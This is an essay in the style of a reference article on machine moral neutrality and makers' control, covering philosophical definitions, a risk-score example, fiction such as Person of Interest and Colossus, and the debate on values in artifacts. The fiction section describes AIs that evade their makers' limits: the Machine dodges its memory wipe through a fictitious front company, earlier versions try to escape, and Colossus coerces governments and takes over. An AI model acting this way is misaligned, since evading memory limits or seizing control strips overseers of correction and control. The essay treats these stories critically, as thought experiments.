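# Whether a capable machine can be morally neutral, and whether its makers can control the consequences of its use

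## Two questions and five meanings of "neutral"

The moral neutrality of machines is a subject in the philosophy of technology and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). It raises two questions. The first is whether a machine that predicts, advises or acts with great skill can be morally neutral, so that good and bad come only from the people who use it. The second is whether the people who build such a machine can determine the good and harm that result from its use. People often take an answer to one question as an answer to both. For example, "It is only a tool" can mean that the machine has no values in it or that its maker cannot control what happens next.

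The claim that a machine is morally neutral and the claim that its makers can control the consequences of its use are separate, and either can be true without the other. Suppose a road map is morally neutral. Its publisher still can't control whether the buyer uses it to drive an ambulance or to burgle houses. An alcohol interlock, which stops a car from starting if it detects alcohol on the driver's breath, is not neutral, because its designers ranked other people's safety above the driver's wish to get home, and the device applies that ranking every time someone turns the key. Yet it does one thing in one place, so its makers can foresee nearly all of its effects. An argument from neutrality to a lack of control, or from a lack of control to neutrality, therefore needs a further premise.

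According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, a technology's consequences for society come from processes that people have only limited control over. This bears only on the second question, and it could be true whether or not a machine is neutral.

### A score for the risk of violence

Looking at a machine stage by stage can help show where a value might get into it. A predictive system is software that turns data about a case into a score for an unknown or future fact, and someone then acts on that score. Imagine a city with 10,000 people on probation, whose probation service hires a software company to predict which of them will become violent.

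The company's data are ten years of city records, with ages, addresses, earlier convictions and later arrests. The target, which is what the program is meant to predict, is whether a person will commit a serious act of violence within two years. Nobody has a record of that, because the police never hear about a lot of violence. So the company trains the program on a proxy, a measurable substitute for the target. The proxy is whether the police arrested the person for a violent offence within two years. The program finds patterns that link the records to later arrests and gives each person a score from 0 to 100. A score of 20 means the police went on to arrest about 20 in every 100 people with a similar record.

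Someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the service will act. Suppose the police will arrest 300 of the 10,000 over the next two years. With the threshold at 20, the service might flag 300 people, of whom the police would later arrest 90 and would not arrest 210. With the same program and the threshold at 10, it might flag 1,000 people, of whom the police would later arrest 190 and would not arrest 810.

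The last stage is the action. The service could send a counsellor every week to the people on its list, or it could send officers to search their homes. The decision in this example is spread over several stages and several people, so it fits less well with the recommendation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* to think of AI systems as decision-machines, though that approach is often useful.

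A language model belongs to the same family, though less obviously. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then on examples and ratings of good answers so that it responds usefully to requests. Because its output is language, it can explain, recommend and argue, which a bare score cannot do. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in steps. It takes in information, chooses an action such as running code or sending an email, takes in the result and chooses again. No person has to review a prediction before the agent acts on it. "Agent" is an engineering term here, and it leaves open whether the program has aims of its own or is a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.

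Any such system has developers who build it (the software company), deployers who put it to work in an organisation (the probation service), and users who operate it (the officer who opens the list). One firm can fill all three roles. The system most affects the people on probation, who have none of these roles.

### Five things the word can mean

Someone who calls a machine neutral may be making any of five claims.

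1. It is an instrument with no values in it. A kitchen knife cuts bread or a hand, and on this view only the cutting is good or bad.
2. It delivers a judgement that needs no value choices. Doctor and patient can both accept a thermometer reading of 39 degrees, whatever else they care about.
3. It has an effect that favours nobody. When the clocks go forward, every household loses the same hour.
4. It is an agent with no aims of its own. An interpreter at a negotiation passes on what each side says and wants nothing from the outcome.
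5. It is an adviser that favours no view. A librarian, asked about abortion, hands over the best books from each side.

The instrument sense is what philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that technical artifacts contain no values and that only their uses can be good or bad. This is a claim about an object, while the other four senses concern a judgement, a result, a will and a piece of advice. Evidence for one sense may therefore do little to support the others.

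Most discussion of language models uses "neutral" in the adviser sense, but two recent papers define that sense differently. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define it as impartiality, meaning not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define it by how people on each side of an issue receive an answer. They keep only the answers that nobody could improve for one side without making them worse for the other, then pick the one that the two sides approve of equally.

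Suppose one answer wins the approval of 80% of one side and 40% of the other, a second wins 65% of both, and a refusal to discuss the matter wins 30% of both. The refusal favours no view, so it could count as neutral on the impartiality definition, and Fisher and colleagues list refusal among the ways to approximate neutrality. On Stray and colleagues' definition, only the 65% answer is neutral, because the refusal, though also balanced, leaves both sides less satisfied than they could be.

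### Where the distinctions come from

Philosophers developed much of this vocabulary to discuss states, not machines. John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *Political Liberalism* (1993) is the usual starting point, began from the fact that citizens of a free country persistently disagree about religion and how to live. He called a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong a "comprehensive doctrine". A state that makes everyone obey its laws needs a defence that does not assume any one such doctrine. Neutrality seems the obvious candidate, though Rawls saw that the word could apply to a procedure, an aim or an effect.

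Rudisill's *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill* explains the distinction between neutrality of procedure and neutrality of aim. A procedure is neutral if its justification rests on no values, or only on values that everyone affected shares. A policy is neutral in aim if the reasons for adopting it do not include promoting a particular doctrine. Neutrality of effect is a stricter standard, under which the consequences of state action must not favour one conception of the good life over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of the neutral state usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside.

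Rawls set it aside too. Dai and Xiao (2025) recount in *Embracing Contradiction* that he thought educational institutions inevitably tilt the social climate and that trying to counteract this is futile. He claimed neutrality of aim for justice as fairness, the theory he defends in *Political Liberalism*. Readers disagree about whether the theory is also neutral in procedure. Rudisill thinks it is, because it builds on ideas already present in the public culture of a democracy, but Rawls himself declines to call it that.

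Neutrality of aim also has a limit. *Liberalism and Capabilities* (Lehning, 1990) reports the 1988 wording, in which the state secures for all citizens an equal opportunity to advance any *permissible* conception of the good. A conception is permissible only if it respects the principles of justice, which rules out a creed that demands obedience from everyone, believers or not. So even a careful claim to neutrality covers only the parties that someone has chosen to include.

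Rawls's categories only partly match the meanings of "neutral" used for machines. Neutrality of effect applies directly. The judgement sense corresponds to the stricter form of neutrality of procedure, which allows no values at all. Neutrality of aim splits in two, because a machine's developers have aims and the machine may or may not have some of its own. The instrument sense has no counterpart in Rawls, because a state is not a simple tool like a kitchen knife.

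Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* offers a scheme that helps to distinguish these meanings. A state adopts a policy with certain intentions and can expect it to have certain effects, and one can ask whether the intentions, the policy or the effects are neutral. Patten's example is a government that makes the majority religion official. The legislators have no opinion on whether the religion is true or valuable. They only expect that the link will give the state more authority in the eyes of many citizens. Their intentions are neutral, yet most people would say that an official religion clearly takes sides. Patten therefore proposes to judge the policy itself by whether it helps or hinders rival ways of life equally. The scheme also works for software, with a developer in place of the state and a system in place of the policy.

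Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher and critic of the neutral state, gave a stricter definition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) explains that, for Raz, a person is neutral in the primary sense only if that person can affect the parties' fortunes, helps or hinders them equally, and does so *because* the effect is equal. Raz called this principled neutrality. Someone who affects the parties equally for some other reason has only by-product neutrality. On these definitions, a machine that acts for no reasons could at best have by-product neutrality, even if it affected the parties equally.

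Raz also remarked that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues build on that remark when they propose to approximate neutrality in AI. I think the remark is compatible, given what a degree requires, with Iwasa's report that Raz thought neutrality between conceptions of the good could not even be approximated, though the two seem slightly at odds.

Whether someone has moved closer to neutrality depends on the base line. Raz held that there are always several base lines and no rational ground for preferring one. His example was Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay had no trade with either country but could supply a commodity that only one of them lacked. If refusing to supply it counts as hindering that country, neutrality requires Uruguay to start deliveries. But on the common understanding, starting deliveries during a war breaks neutrality.

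### The violence score under five tests

Suppose the city in the earlier example has an eastern and a western half, with 5,000 people on probation in each. Over two years, 250 people in each half commit a serious act of violence. But the police patrol the east more heavily, so they arrest 200 of the 250 there and only 100 in the west. A program that learns from such arrests will give people an average score of 4 in the east and 2 in the west.

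This program easily passes the agent test, since it only computes numbers and has nothing to gain from them. It also passes the adviser test, because it offers no opinion on prisons, policing or anything else that citizens dispute. It is neutral in aim, as nobody at the company or in the probation service meant to treat the east more harshly. But it fails the effect test, because using one threshold for the whole city puts more people in the east on the list. Whom that favours depends on the last stage, when the service acts on the list. If the service sends officers to search homes, the east carries an extra burden, but if it sends counsellors, the west goes short of help.

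The service could repair this by lowering the threshold in the west until both halves receive the same number of visits. The system would then pass the effect test, at least for visits per district. But it would fail the judgement test, because somebody had to choose equality between districts over equality between men and women or between the young and the old. Whether it passes the instrument test depends on whether the choice to train on arrests put a value into the program or was only something its developers did, and philosophers disagree about that.

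Raz's point about base lines applies here too. Suppose that before the software arrived, officers chose 300 people to visit by hunch, and 270 of them lived in the east. With the original program and a single threshold, 200 of the 300 might live there. The city would then be more neutral between its two halves than it was when officers relied on hunches, but the east would still get 50 more visits than it would under an equal split.

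## Stories of machines that predict and govern

A thought experiment changes one thing and keeps most of the world fixed, so that people can see what follows from a principle they hold. Several works of fiction can serve as thought experiments about machines that predict. In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011 to 2016), a machine predicts violence almost perfectly, and its maker tries to limit what anyone can do with it. In Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956), a man reads a prediction about himself. The machine in Isaac Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) has a wish of its own. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the makers give up every means of stopping their machine.

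### How Finch limits the Machine

In *Person of Interest*, Harold Finch, a reclusive software billionaire, builds a surveillance system called the Machine for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It takes in emails, phone calls and camera footage and identifies people who will soon be involved in planned violence. Finch meant it to stop terrorism, but it also detects ordinary murders, so he teaches it to keep two lists. He explains them in the first episode, whose script is on the *Pilot* page of the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki. Events that would cause massive loss of life are "relevant", and the Machine reports them to the National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI. The rest are "irrelevant", and the Machine erases that list every night at midnight.

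Finch's business partner, Nathan Ingram, objects that everyone is relevant to someone. He secretly builds a back door that gives him the irrelevant cases, and he tries to save the people on the list himself. According to miss-lapin's *Person of Interest: Zero Day* (2024), an episode summary on the forum MetaFilter, he has saved five and lost seven by the time Finch finds out. Finch cuts off his access, arguing that there is a greater good involved, and doesn't notice that the next number on the screen is Ingram's own. After Ingram's death Finch reopens the back door and hires John Reese, a former CIA agent, to act on what comes through it. (In the first episode Finch says he built the back door himself. Later episodes give it to Ingram.)

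Finch's main safeguard is that nobody can operate the Machine. The government feeds it data and gets back the social security number of someone to investigate, but can't search the data or inspect the reasoning. In a flashback to 2005, described in All The Tropes' *Person of Interest/Recap/S01/E11*, Ingram tells an NSA deputy director that this design protects people's rights because no human has access, and that nobody can aim the system at particular targets. According to TV Tropes, Finch also gives the government no plans or documentation, so that it can't adapt the technology for other purposes.

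The closure does not limit what people do with the output. Government agents kill many of the people whose numbers they receive. Finch also wrote an exception into it. If the Machine crashes badly enough, it will call a public payphone and give whoever answers full access for 24 hours. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company, releases a virus to cause such a crash and take the call. Finch reroutes the line, but two people still get full access, and one of them is Root, a hacker who has forced him to help by threatening to kill his former fiancée.

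The back door gives Finch only nine-digit numbers. He tells Reese that he kept the output this small because he would lose his access if anyone discovered the back door. He also gives a moral reason in an episode covered by the MetaFilter summary *Person of Interest: Nothing to Hide*. Unlike a company that sells personal data, he says, the Machine passes on nothing it collects except the numbers. But a number doesn't show whether its owner is the victim or the perpetrator. The first number in the series belongs to Diane Hansen, a prosecutor. Finch and Reese assume that someone wants to kill her, and Reese is ready to shoot in her defence when he overhears her telling corrupt police officers to murder a colleague. Finch had told Reese that the information was "incomplete, but it's never wrong", and Hansen was indeed involved in a murder plot.

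The limit also does little to protect privacy. Reese cannot see the Machine's data, so he has to collect much of it again. To find out what Hansen's number means, he breaks into her home, copies the files on her laptop, taps her phone and watches her through a hidden camera. Government agents also misread a number. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine* describes an episode in which the Machine predicts that an assassin will crash a passenger plane to kill one man on board. The agents who receive the warning think the danger is that his testimony would cause embarrassment.

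Finch's last limit is on the Machine's memory. Every midnight it deletes everything except its core code and the relevant numbers, then restarts 1.618 seconds later. Finch had noticed that it was altering its own code to look after him, which was more than he wanted from a machine. He had built 43 versions, and all but one had tried to escape, kill him or kill the other versions. He told Ingram that letting the Machine grow beyond its programming was an existential risk.

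The Machine gets around the daily deletion of its memories by inventing a businessman, Ernest Thornhill, who exists only in records. Each day it prints out its memories before they are deleted, and the next day typists at Thornhill's company re-enter them without knowing what they are typing. When Finch has to rebuild the Machine in the fifth season, he lets it remember. At first it cannot tell past from present. It classes Finch and his friends as threats because of violence it once saw them commit, and it sends an assassin after Reese. Finch repairs it by showing it the people the team has saved.

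### A rival that obeys

The series pairs the Machine with Samaritan, a system that one of Finch's former colleagues designed for the same purpose. PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* describes Samaritan as open, meaning that its operators can see all the information it gathers and every conclusion it reaches. By the third season it belongs to Decima, whose director of operations, John Greer, offers it to a US senator. Greer complains that the ethics of the Machine's creator have compromised it, and promises that Samaritan "not only listens but obeys".

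Greer presents Samaritan as neutral in the instrument sense, meaning that it has no values of its own and the customer supplies them. But Greer, rather than the senator, controls it. The senator gives Decima 24 hours of the NSA's surveillance feeds from New York so that it can find a terrorist, and Greer first instructs Samaritan to find Harold Finch. In the following season, Samaritan buys and sells newspapers to get rid of troublesome journalists and rearranges the government of a small town to hide a factory. Greer approves because he thinks people have governed the world badly and wants Samaritan to take over.

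Finch has an earlier chance to prevent this. In "Death Benefit", an episode from April 2014, the Machine sends him the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman who chairs the House Rules Committee and speaks against government surveillance. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Finch and Reese assume McCourt is a victim. Reese fires a few shots near him so that he will qualify for Secret Service protection, then joins the protection team under a stolen identity. Armed men from Decima are following McCourt, so Reese kidnaps him to keep him safe. But a captured Decima man's phone contains orders to protect McCourt, who has promised to hurry Samaritan's legislation through Congress in return for insider stock tips.

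Reese concludes that he and his friends are the threat to McCourt, and that the Machine wants them to kill him. Finch admits this is possible, if one death would save a great many lives. He asks McCourt to call off the deal, tries to pay him and threatens to expose him, but McCourt refuses because he believes he is giving the country a reliable system. In the argument that follows, described in Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit*, Reese points out that the government has been killing people on the Machine's information for years, and that this would be one life for many. Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin who now works with them, says they have saved people only by trusting the Machine, so they should trust it now. Finch answers that if the Machine is asking them to commit murder, "that's a place I can't go".

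Reese goes into McCourt's room with a gun but spares him. McCourt then helps pass Samaritan's legislation, and people die as a result. *Who watches the watchers?*, a review in Catholic World Report, admires the team's refusal to kill him but accepts that it led to deaths.

The wiki treats the episode as a version of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. The comparison leaves out much of what makes Finch's position hard. The bystander knows what each choice will bring about, while Finch has only a nine-digit number and Reese's theory about what it means. On one reading, the Machine didn't ask for anything. A number means that someone will soon be involved in violence, and Reese, acting on the number, fires the first shots near McCourt.

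Shaw's argument has a gap even if Reese is right about the message. The Machine has earned trust in its predictions of who is about to be involved in a killing, but even a perfect record of such predictions doesn't establish that it is right about whether to kill a corrupt man who has attacked nobody. Someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters could still rely on the Machine here, since it is very good at predicting deaths, but Finch doesn't hold that view. In a later episode, while teaching the Machine chess, he tells it that people are not pieces and that it can't assign more value to some than to others.

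### Three older machines

In "The Minority Report", police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Three mutants known as precogs see the future, computers compare their reports, and the police act when at least two agree. The system predicts that its founder and head, John Anderton, will kill a retired general he has never met. The three reports describe different futures. In the first, Anderton commits the murder. In the second, he has read that prediction and decides not to kill. In the third, he has also learned that the general plans to publish the second report as proof that the police imprison innocent people, and he kills the general to save the system. The computers treat the first and third reports as a majority because both predict murder.

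Dick varies who gets to read the prediction. An ordinary suspect never sees the report, so it can't change what he does. Anderton can see it because of his job, and he warns his successor that the same thing could happen to him. Finch and Reese are in a similar position in "Death Benefit", where the prediction may be about them.

Asimov's Multivac holds information on nearly everyone and calculates how likely each person is to commit a crime. Officials use it to stop crimes in advance. When it reports that a man named Joseph Manners may be planning a serious one, they confine him to his house, but the probability rises. The danger comes from his teenage son, whom the system counts under his father's record. The boy has asked Multivac how to help his father, and it has given him instructions that would destroy the machine. An official finally asks Multivac what it wants for itself, and it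 answers that it wants to die.

The officials had treated Multivac as neutral in the agent sense, as something that reports on other people's plans and has none of its own. Its answers about everyone else were accurate, so they had no reason to think otherwise. Asimov suggests that all the world's troubles have become too great a burden for the machine, but he doesn't explain how a calculating system could come to feel a burden. The story shows what a machine's wish to die would do to a society that relied on it, but readers learn very little about whether a real system could have such a wish.

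In *Colossus*, the scientist Charles Forbin builds a computer to control America's nuclear missiles. He seals it off so that neither an enemy can sabotage it nor a frightened president override it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link, Colossus launches missiles until they restore it. The two machines then join and take control of the world, promising an end to war.

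Forbin and Finch both shut people out of their machines to prevent misuse, and Forbin does so more thoroughly. The important difference is that Colossus fires its own missiles, whereas the Machine, for most of the series, sends a number to a person, who can refuse to act on it. McCourt survives because of such a refusal. The same arrangement also leaves government agents free to kill people on the relevant list, so having a person at the last stage makes refusal possible but doesn't make good conduct any more certain.

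### What the creators were exploring

In Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, the show's creator, Jonathan Nolan, said that he and the other writers took much of the Machine's design from Total Information Awareness, a US data-mining project from the years after 2001. They asked how anyone could build such a system conscientiously and keep it from being used against political rivals. A black box seemed the simplest answer. Nolan compared it to Gmail, whose users accept that software reads their messages on the promise that no person will. He called the series a mechanism "for posing questions, not supplying answers".

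In Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity*, Nolan says that Finch made a life when he built the Machine, then turned it back into a machine by preventing it from growing. In *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, Greg Plageman, who ran the series with Nolan, compares the race to build artificial intelligence to the race for the atomic bomb. He told Maass that Finch had at least tried to make a machine with some sympathy for humankind, and that someone else might not try.

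Nolan acknowledged that the series takes for granted that the Machine exists and that it could be a good thing in the right hands. The PopMatters essay criticizes the series for also assuming without question that terrorists threaten Americans every day and that only the Machine holds them off. That assumption makes the case for surveillance much stronger before anyone has argued about it.

### What a story can establish

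A single consistent story can refute a claim about all cases, however unlikely the story is. "Death Benefit" refutes the claim that if a machine's predictions are always right, it is always right to do what they seem to call for. In that story, the prediction may well be right, and a decent person still has a serious reason to refuse. Similarly, Finch's limits on the Machine show that privacy and safety can conflict, because the less it reveals, the more easily its users misjudge whom to protect.

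Stories can't show how often such conflicts arise or how they usually end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the standard objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). An author chooses what happens in a story, so the story is not a sample of anything, and people who cite it as though it had happened are reasoning from evidence that doesn't exist. They can do this even when they know the story is false, because it still gives them a starting point for their thinking.

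In *Person of Interest*, every limit Finch places on his machine fails, but the plot depends on those failures, so they are poor evidence about engineering. The detail of the story can also mislead viewers, because each step makes the next feel more believable even though every added step makes the whole sequence less likely. For Samaritan to take over, somebody has to build a second machine, a private company has to get hold of it, the government has to supply the data, the operators have to abuse it, and everyone else has to fail to stop them. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 17%.

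Most of these stories also assume accurate prediction. Nolan told Gizmodo that the science-fictional part of his series is that the Machine works. Real police systems are far less accurate, which changes the moral problem. In the earlier example of the probation service, the police later arrested 90 of the 300 people with the highest scores. If Finch's numbers were no more accurate, about seven in ten of the people whose homes Reese broke into would not have gone on to be involved in violence. Finch agonises over whether to act on a true prediction. These stories offer much less help to someone using an ordinary predictive system, who has to decide how many people to treat wrongly for the sake of the others.

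The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a good case for fiction as a tool of moral thought in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). Philosophers who invent short examples tell the reader in advance which facts matter. In life, noticing those facts is a large part of the moral work, and a novel can give a reader practice at it. Her argument was about novelists such as Henry James, but it fits "Death Benefit" fairly well. The trolley problem presents the choice at the start, with one person on one track and five on the other, whereas Finch spends most of the episode protecting McCourt before it occurs to anyone that there might be a choice to make.

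## Whether a tool can have values in it

Greer's sales pitch for Samaritan in *Person of Interest* depends on the value-neutrality thesis. Boaz Miller reports in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that philosophers of technology widely reject the thesis, but that developers and the general public often take it for granted. Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, gives the fullest defence of it, and much of the recent debate is about whether his argument works.

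### Pitt's argument

Pitt's chapter *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014), in Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, starts from a National Rifle Association bumper sticker. Pitt admits that people rarely kill with their bare hands, but thinks that when someone uses a gun, the person does the killing. Miller reconstructs the argument behind this as two premises and a conclusion.

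1. If an artifact contains values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artifact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. So artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt never defends the first premise directly. Miller traces it to Pitt's pragmatism, the view that a distinction means nothing unless it makes a practical difference to somebody. The premise also fits Pitt's definition of a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" that motivates people to act.

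Pitt supports the second premise with a challenge about a bridge. In 1980, the political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that Robert Moses, a powerful New York planner, deliberately built overpasses on the Long Island parkways too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Pitt imagines a blueprint of one of these overpasses and asks someone to point to the value in it. The obvious choice is the arrow marked with the bridge's height, but Pitt argues that this is only a distance, like the depth of the roadbed, which is also on the blueprint and which nobody would call a value. The finished bridge contains bricks and stones, but nothing that could be identified as a value by its colour or weight.

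He also asks whose values an artifact would contain. The football stadium at his university, for example, means prestige to the president, a possible career to the players, and everything good about the university to some supporters.

The word "trivial" in the conclusion allows a weaker claim, which Pitt says he mainly defends. Following the philosopher Richard Rudner, he holds that every human decision involves values. Designers, managers, factory staff and marketers all make decisions about a product. If each decision put a value into it, the product would contain so many that nobody could tell them apart, and saying that it contained values would add nothing to saying that people made it.

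This weaker claim has a gap, because a historian might still be able to trace one feature of an overpass, such as its height, to one decision made for one reason, even though thousands of decisions may go into the whole structure.

### Finding the value in the blueprint

Miller objects that the first premise confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can find it. Pitt's definition also risks settling the matter in advance, because if values are endorsements, it is hard to see how concrete could contain one. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. This definition allows someone to value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any, and it leaves open whether objects can embody values.

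He adds that values in objects often work because people overlook them. High bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never think about it. A law that kept Black New Yorkers off the beaches would probably have met opposition, but few people notice the height of a bridge.

In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) also rejects the neutrality thesis but thinks this reply fails. Something can be hard to notice and still be identifiable. Most people could not tell from Twitter's code whether it promotes its owner's posts, but a good programmer could. To refute the first premise, Miller would need an example of a value in an artifact that nobody could identify, and he doesn't give one. Heyndels seems right, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the second premise.

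Here Miller offers a principle. An artifact embodies a value if three things are true:

- it has a function that is itself value-laden;
- it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively;
- those features have no other reasonable justification.

Spikes on a bench meet all three conditions if their only purpose is to keep homeless people from sleeping there. An ordinary armrest may not, because it also helps older people stand up. The principle also suggests how to distinguish the two numbers on Pitt's blueprint. A road needs a bed of a certain depth to carry traffic, but if the bridge's height serves only to keep buses out, the value is in the height. Winner began his own inquiry this way, by wondering whether the overpasses were so low for a reason.

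Heyndels thinks Pitt goes wrong earlier, by treating a bridge as a merely physical object. A complete list of a hammer's physical properties would not include what the hammer is for or whether it is a good one. Yet engineers routinely describe artifacts by their functions, and historians can find out what someone built an artifact to do. If an artifact had no values because nobody can weigh them, by the same reasoning a hammer would have no function.

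Miller answers the question about the stadium with a comparison to money. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars even if a few people don't believe it, because enough people do. A cross in a church can embody a religious value in the same way. He accepts that the stadium is a less clear case, but points out that a university with no interest in football would have built something much smaller.

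### Why it might matter

Even if artifacts can have values in them, Pitt can still call this trivial. Miller replies that artifacts last. Moses designed his bridges when racial segregation was widespread in the United States, and they kept blocking buses after many people had changed their minds about segregation. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system.

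Old software is also hard to replace because the people who wrote it have often left, and nobody else fully knows what it does. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that read 8-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal.

These examples show why designers' choices matter, but they don't show that the values are in the artifacts. If a landslide blocked the road to the beach for fifty years, it would keep bus passengers away just as effectively, and nobody would say that the rocks embodied racism. Durability therefore supports Miller's argument only if he has already shown that the bridge differs from the landslide. His principle distinguishes them by the reasons for the bridge's design.

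### The dike and the knife

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, who also contributed a chapter to the 2014 collection, developed the best-known account of embodied value. An embodied value belongs to an artifact because of how people designed it, apart from any one use. They compare a sea dike with a kitchen knife. Engineers design a dike to protect people from floods, so safety is part of its function. A knife's function is to cut, and although cutting vegetables may be good for someone's health, health is not part of that function.

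Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, summarizes van de Poel and Kroes's account, in which an artifact embodies a value under two conditions. Its designers must have designed it for that value, and the properties they gave it must be able to achieve or contribute to the value in the right circumstances. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore distinguish the value designers intend, the value the artifact embodies, and the value people realize by using it. If engineers build a dike out of sand that the first storm will wash away, they intend safety, but the dike doesn't embody it. If they build a good dike and the town lets animals dig tunnels through it, the dike embodies safety at first, but the town may still flood.

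A defender of neutrality could say that a dike holds back water, just as a knife cuts bread, and that safety is something people get as a result. The contrast between the dike and the knife depends partly on calling the dike's function "protection", which implies that flooding is bad. But engineers decide how high to build a dike by asking how much flooding people can tolerate, so "protection" explains its design better than "holding back water" does.

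Tollon presents two objections to this account from the philosopher Michael Klenk. First, if designers' intentions determine an artifact's value, that value is fixed from the start, even though people often find new uses for things. Second, two engineers could make physically identical objects for different purposes. On this account, the objects would embody different values, and nobody could tell which was which by examining them.

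Heyndels responds to the first objection by distinguishing the function designers intended from the function users later give an artifact. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but many people have used it for that. An artifact most clearly embodies a value when its original purpose matches most of its later uses, as with sea dikes. When they differ, the artifact can come to embody a different value from its original one.

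### What an object makes easy

Klenk's own account relies on affordances, the actions that an object makes possible or easy for a given user. A desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to a small animal. According to Klenk, an artifact embodies a value if it enables valuable actions, whether or not anyone takes them, so people can identify that value without knowing what the designer was thinking.

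This seems to give artifacts too many values. A kitchen knife makes it possible to prepare a meal, open a parcel or stab someone, so it would have good and bad values at once. Tollon therefore proposes to grade affordances by their force, meaning how strongly an object invites an action. A handgun and an AK-47 both make killing possible, but the AK-47 invites it with more force because its designers meant it to be as lethal as possible. A kitchen knife presumably invites killing with much less force.

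*Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'*, a reply to Pitt, gives the example of a gun whose two-part trigger needs adult-sized hands. The design reduces an affordance by making the gun harder for a child to fire. People would still kill people with such guns, but fewer of the shooters would be young children. Pitt could accept this and say that the trigger is only metal, while the concern for children belongs to the manufacturer. But the trigger would work just as well for an owner who had never thought about children.

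The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek in a tradition that sees technology as a mediator between people and the world. In his view, a gun changes the situation because the person holding it becomes a potential gunman and an opponent becomes a potential victim. When someone fires, he says, agency lies in the person and the gun together.

Miller doubts this can persuade everyone, because it relies on how people experience an object. He carried an M-16 during about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later. Tollon's account can partly explain the difference, because it allows the same affordance to matter more to one person than to another.

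Someone could grant that artifacts have values and still call them neutral because the good and bad ones always cancel out. Heyndels calls this a weak version of the thesis and doubts that anyone could add up the values, or that they would sum to zero every time. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, also thinks that technologies are charged towards both good and evil, but he concludes that they are never neutral. The two-part trigger supports Floridi. It makes accidental shootings by children less likely and does much less to hinder an adult who wants to defend a home, so the good and the bad can change separately.

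### Bridges and furnaces

The case of Moses's bridges depends on disputed history. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Bernward Joerges challenged that evidence in 1999, as did Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper. Miller takes no side and treats the story as true for the sake of argument. Heyndels takes the dispute to show that people can investigate values in artifacts like any other historical matter, by checking sources and looking for other explanations.

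If Moses had no racist purpose, the bridges don't embody racism on van de Poel and Kroes's account. On an affordance account, they are bad for people who rely on buses, whatever Moses wanted. Pitt imagines that manufacturers respond to the low bridges by selling lower buses, so that everyone can reach the beach. Someone who holds an affordance account can say that this changes the bridges' value, even though the bridges are physically the same.

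According to the value-neutrality thesis, artifacts *cannot* embody values. Heyndels notes that an imaginary counterexample would therefore refute it as well as a real one. This makes the historical dispute about Moses's motives less important, but it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. Even if Moses had confessed to prejudice, Pitt would still say that it explained why the bridges were built but wasn't embodied in them.

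The philosopher Eric Katz uses the furnaces in the Nazi death camps as an example. They had more chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, so that they could burn bodies faster. They had no decoration, and they did not keep different people's ashes apart, since no family would be coming to bury them. Katz concludes that the builders designed evil into the furnaces themselves. The furnaces also fit Miller's principle well, because mass murder explains these features and it is hard to think of another reason for them.

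Miller argues that whether artifacts can have values in them makes a practical difference. Suppose that most people have turned into zombies and the survivors are thinking of building death camps for them. If artifacts are neutral, the survivors must weigh the camps' possible good uses against the bad ones, and in an extreme emergency the good might outweigh the bad. But if such camps embody evil, nobody should build them even then.

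Miller's argument here is weaker than the example. Under the neutrality thesis, an object need not have any good uses. Someone who accepts the thesis can still hold that nobody may ever build a death camp, because its intended use is murder and murder is always wrong. So the thesis doesn't require engineers to weigh anything, though it may make the subject easier to avoid.

### Systems that learn

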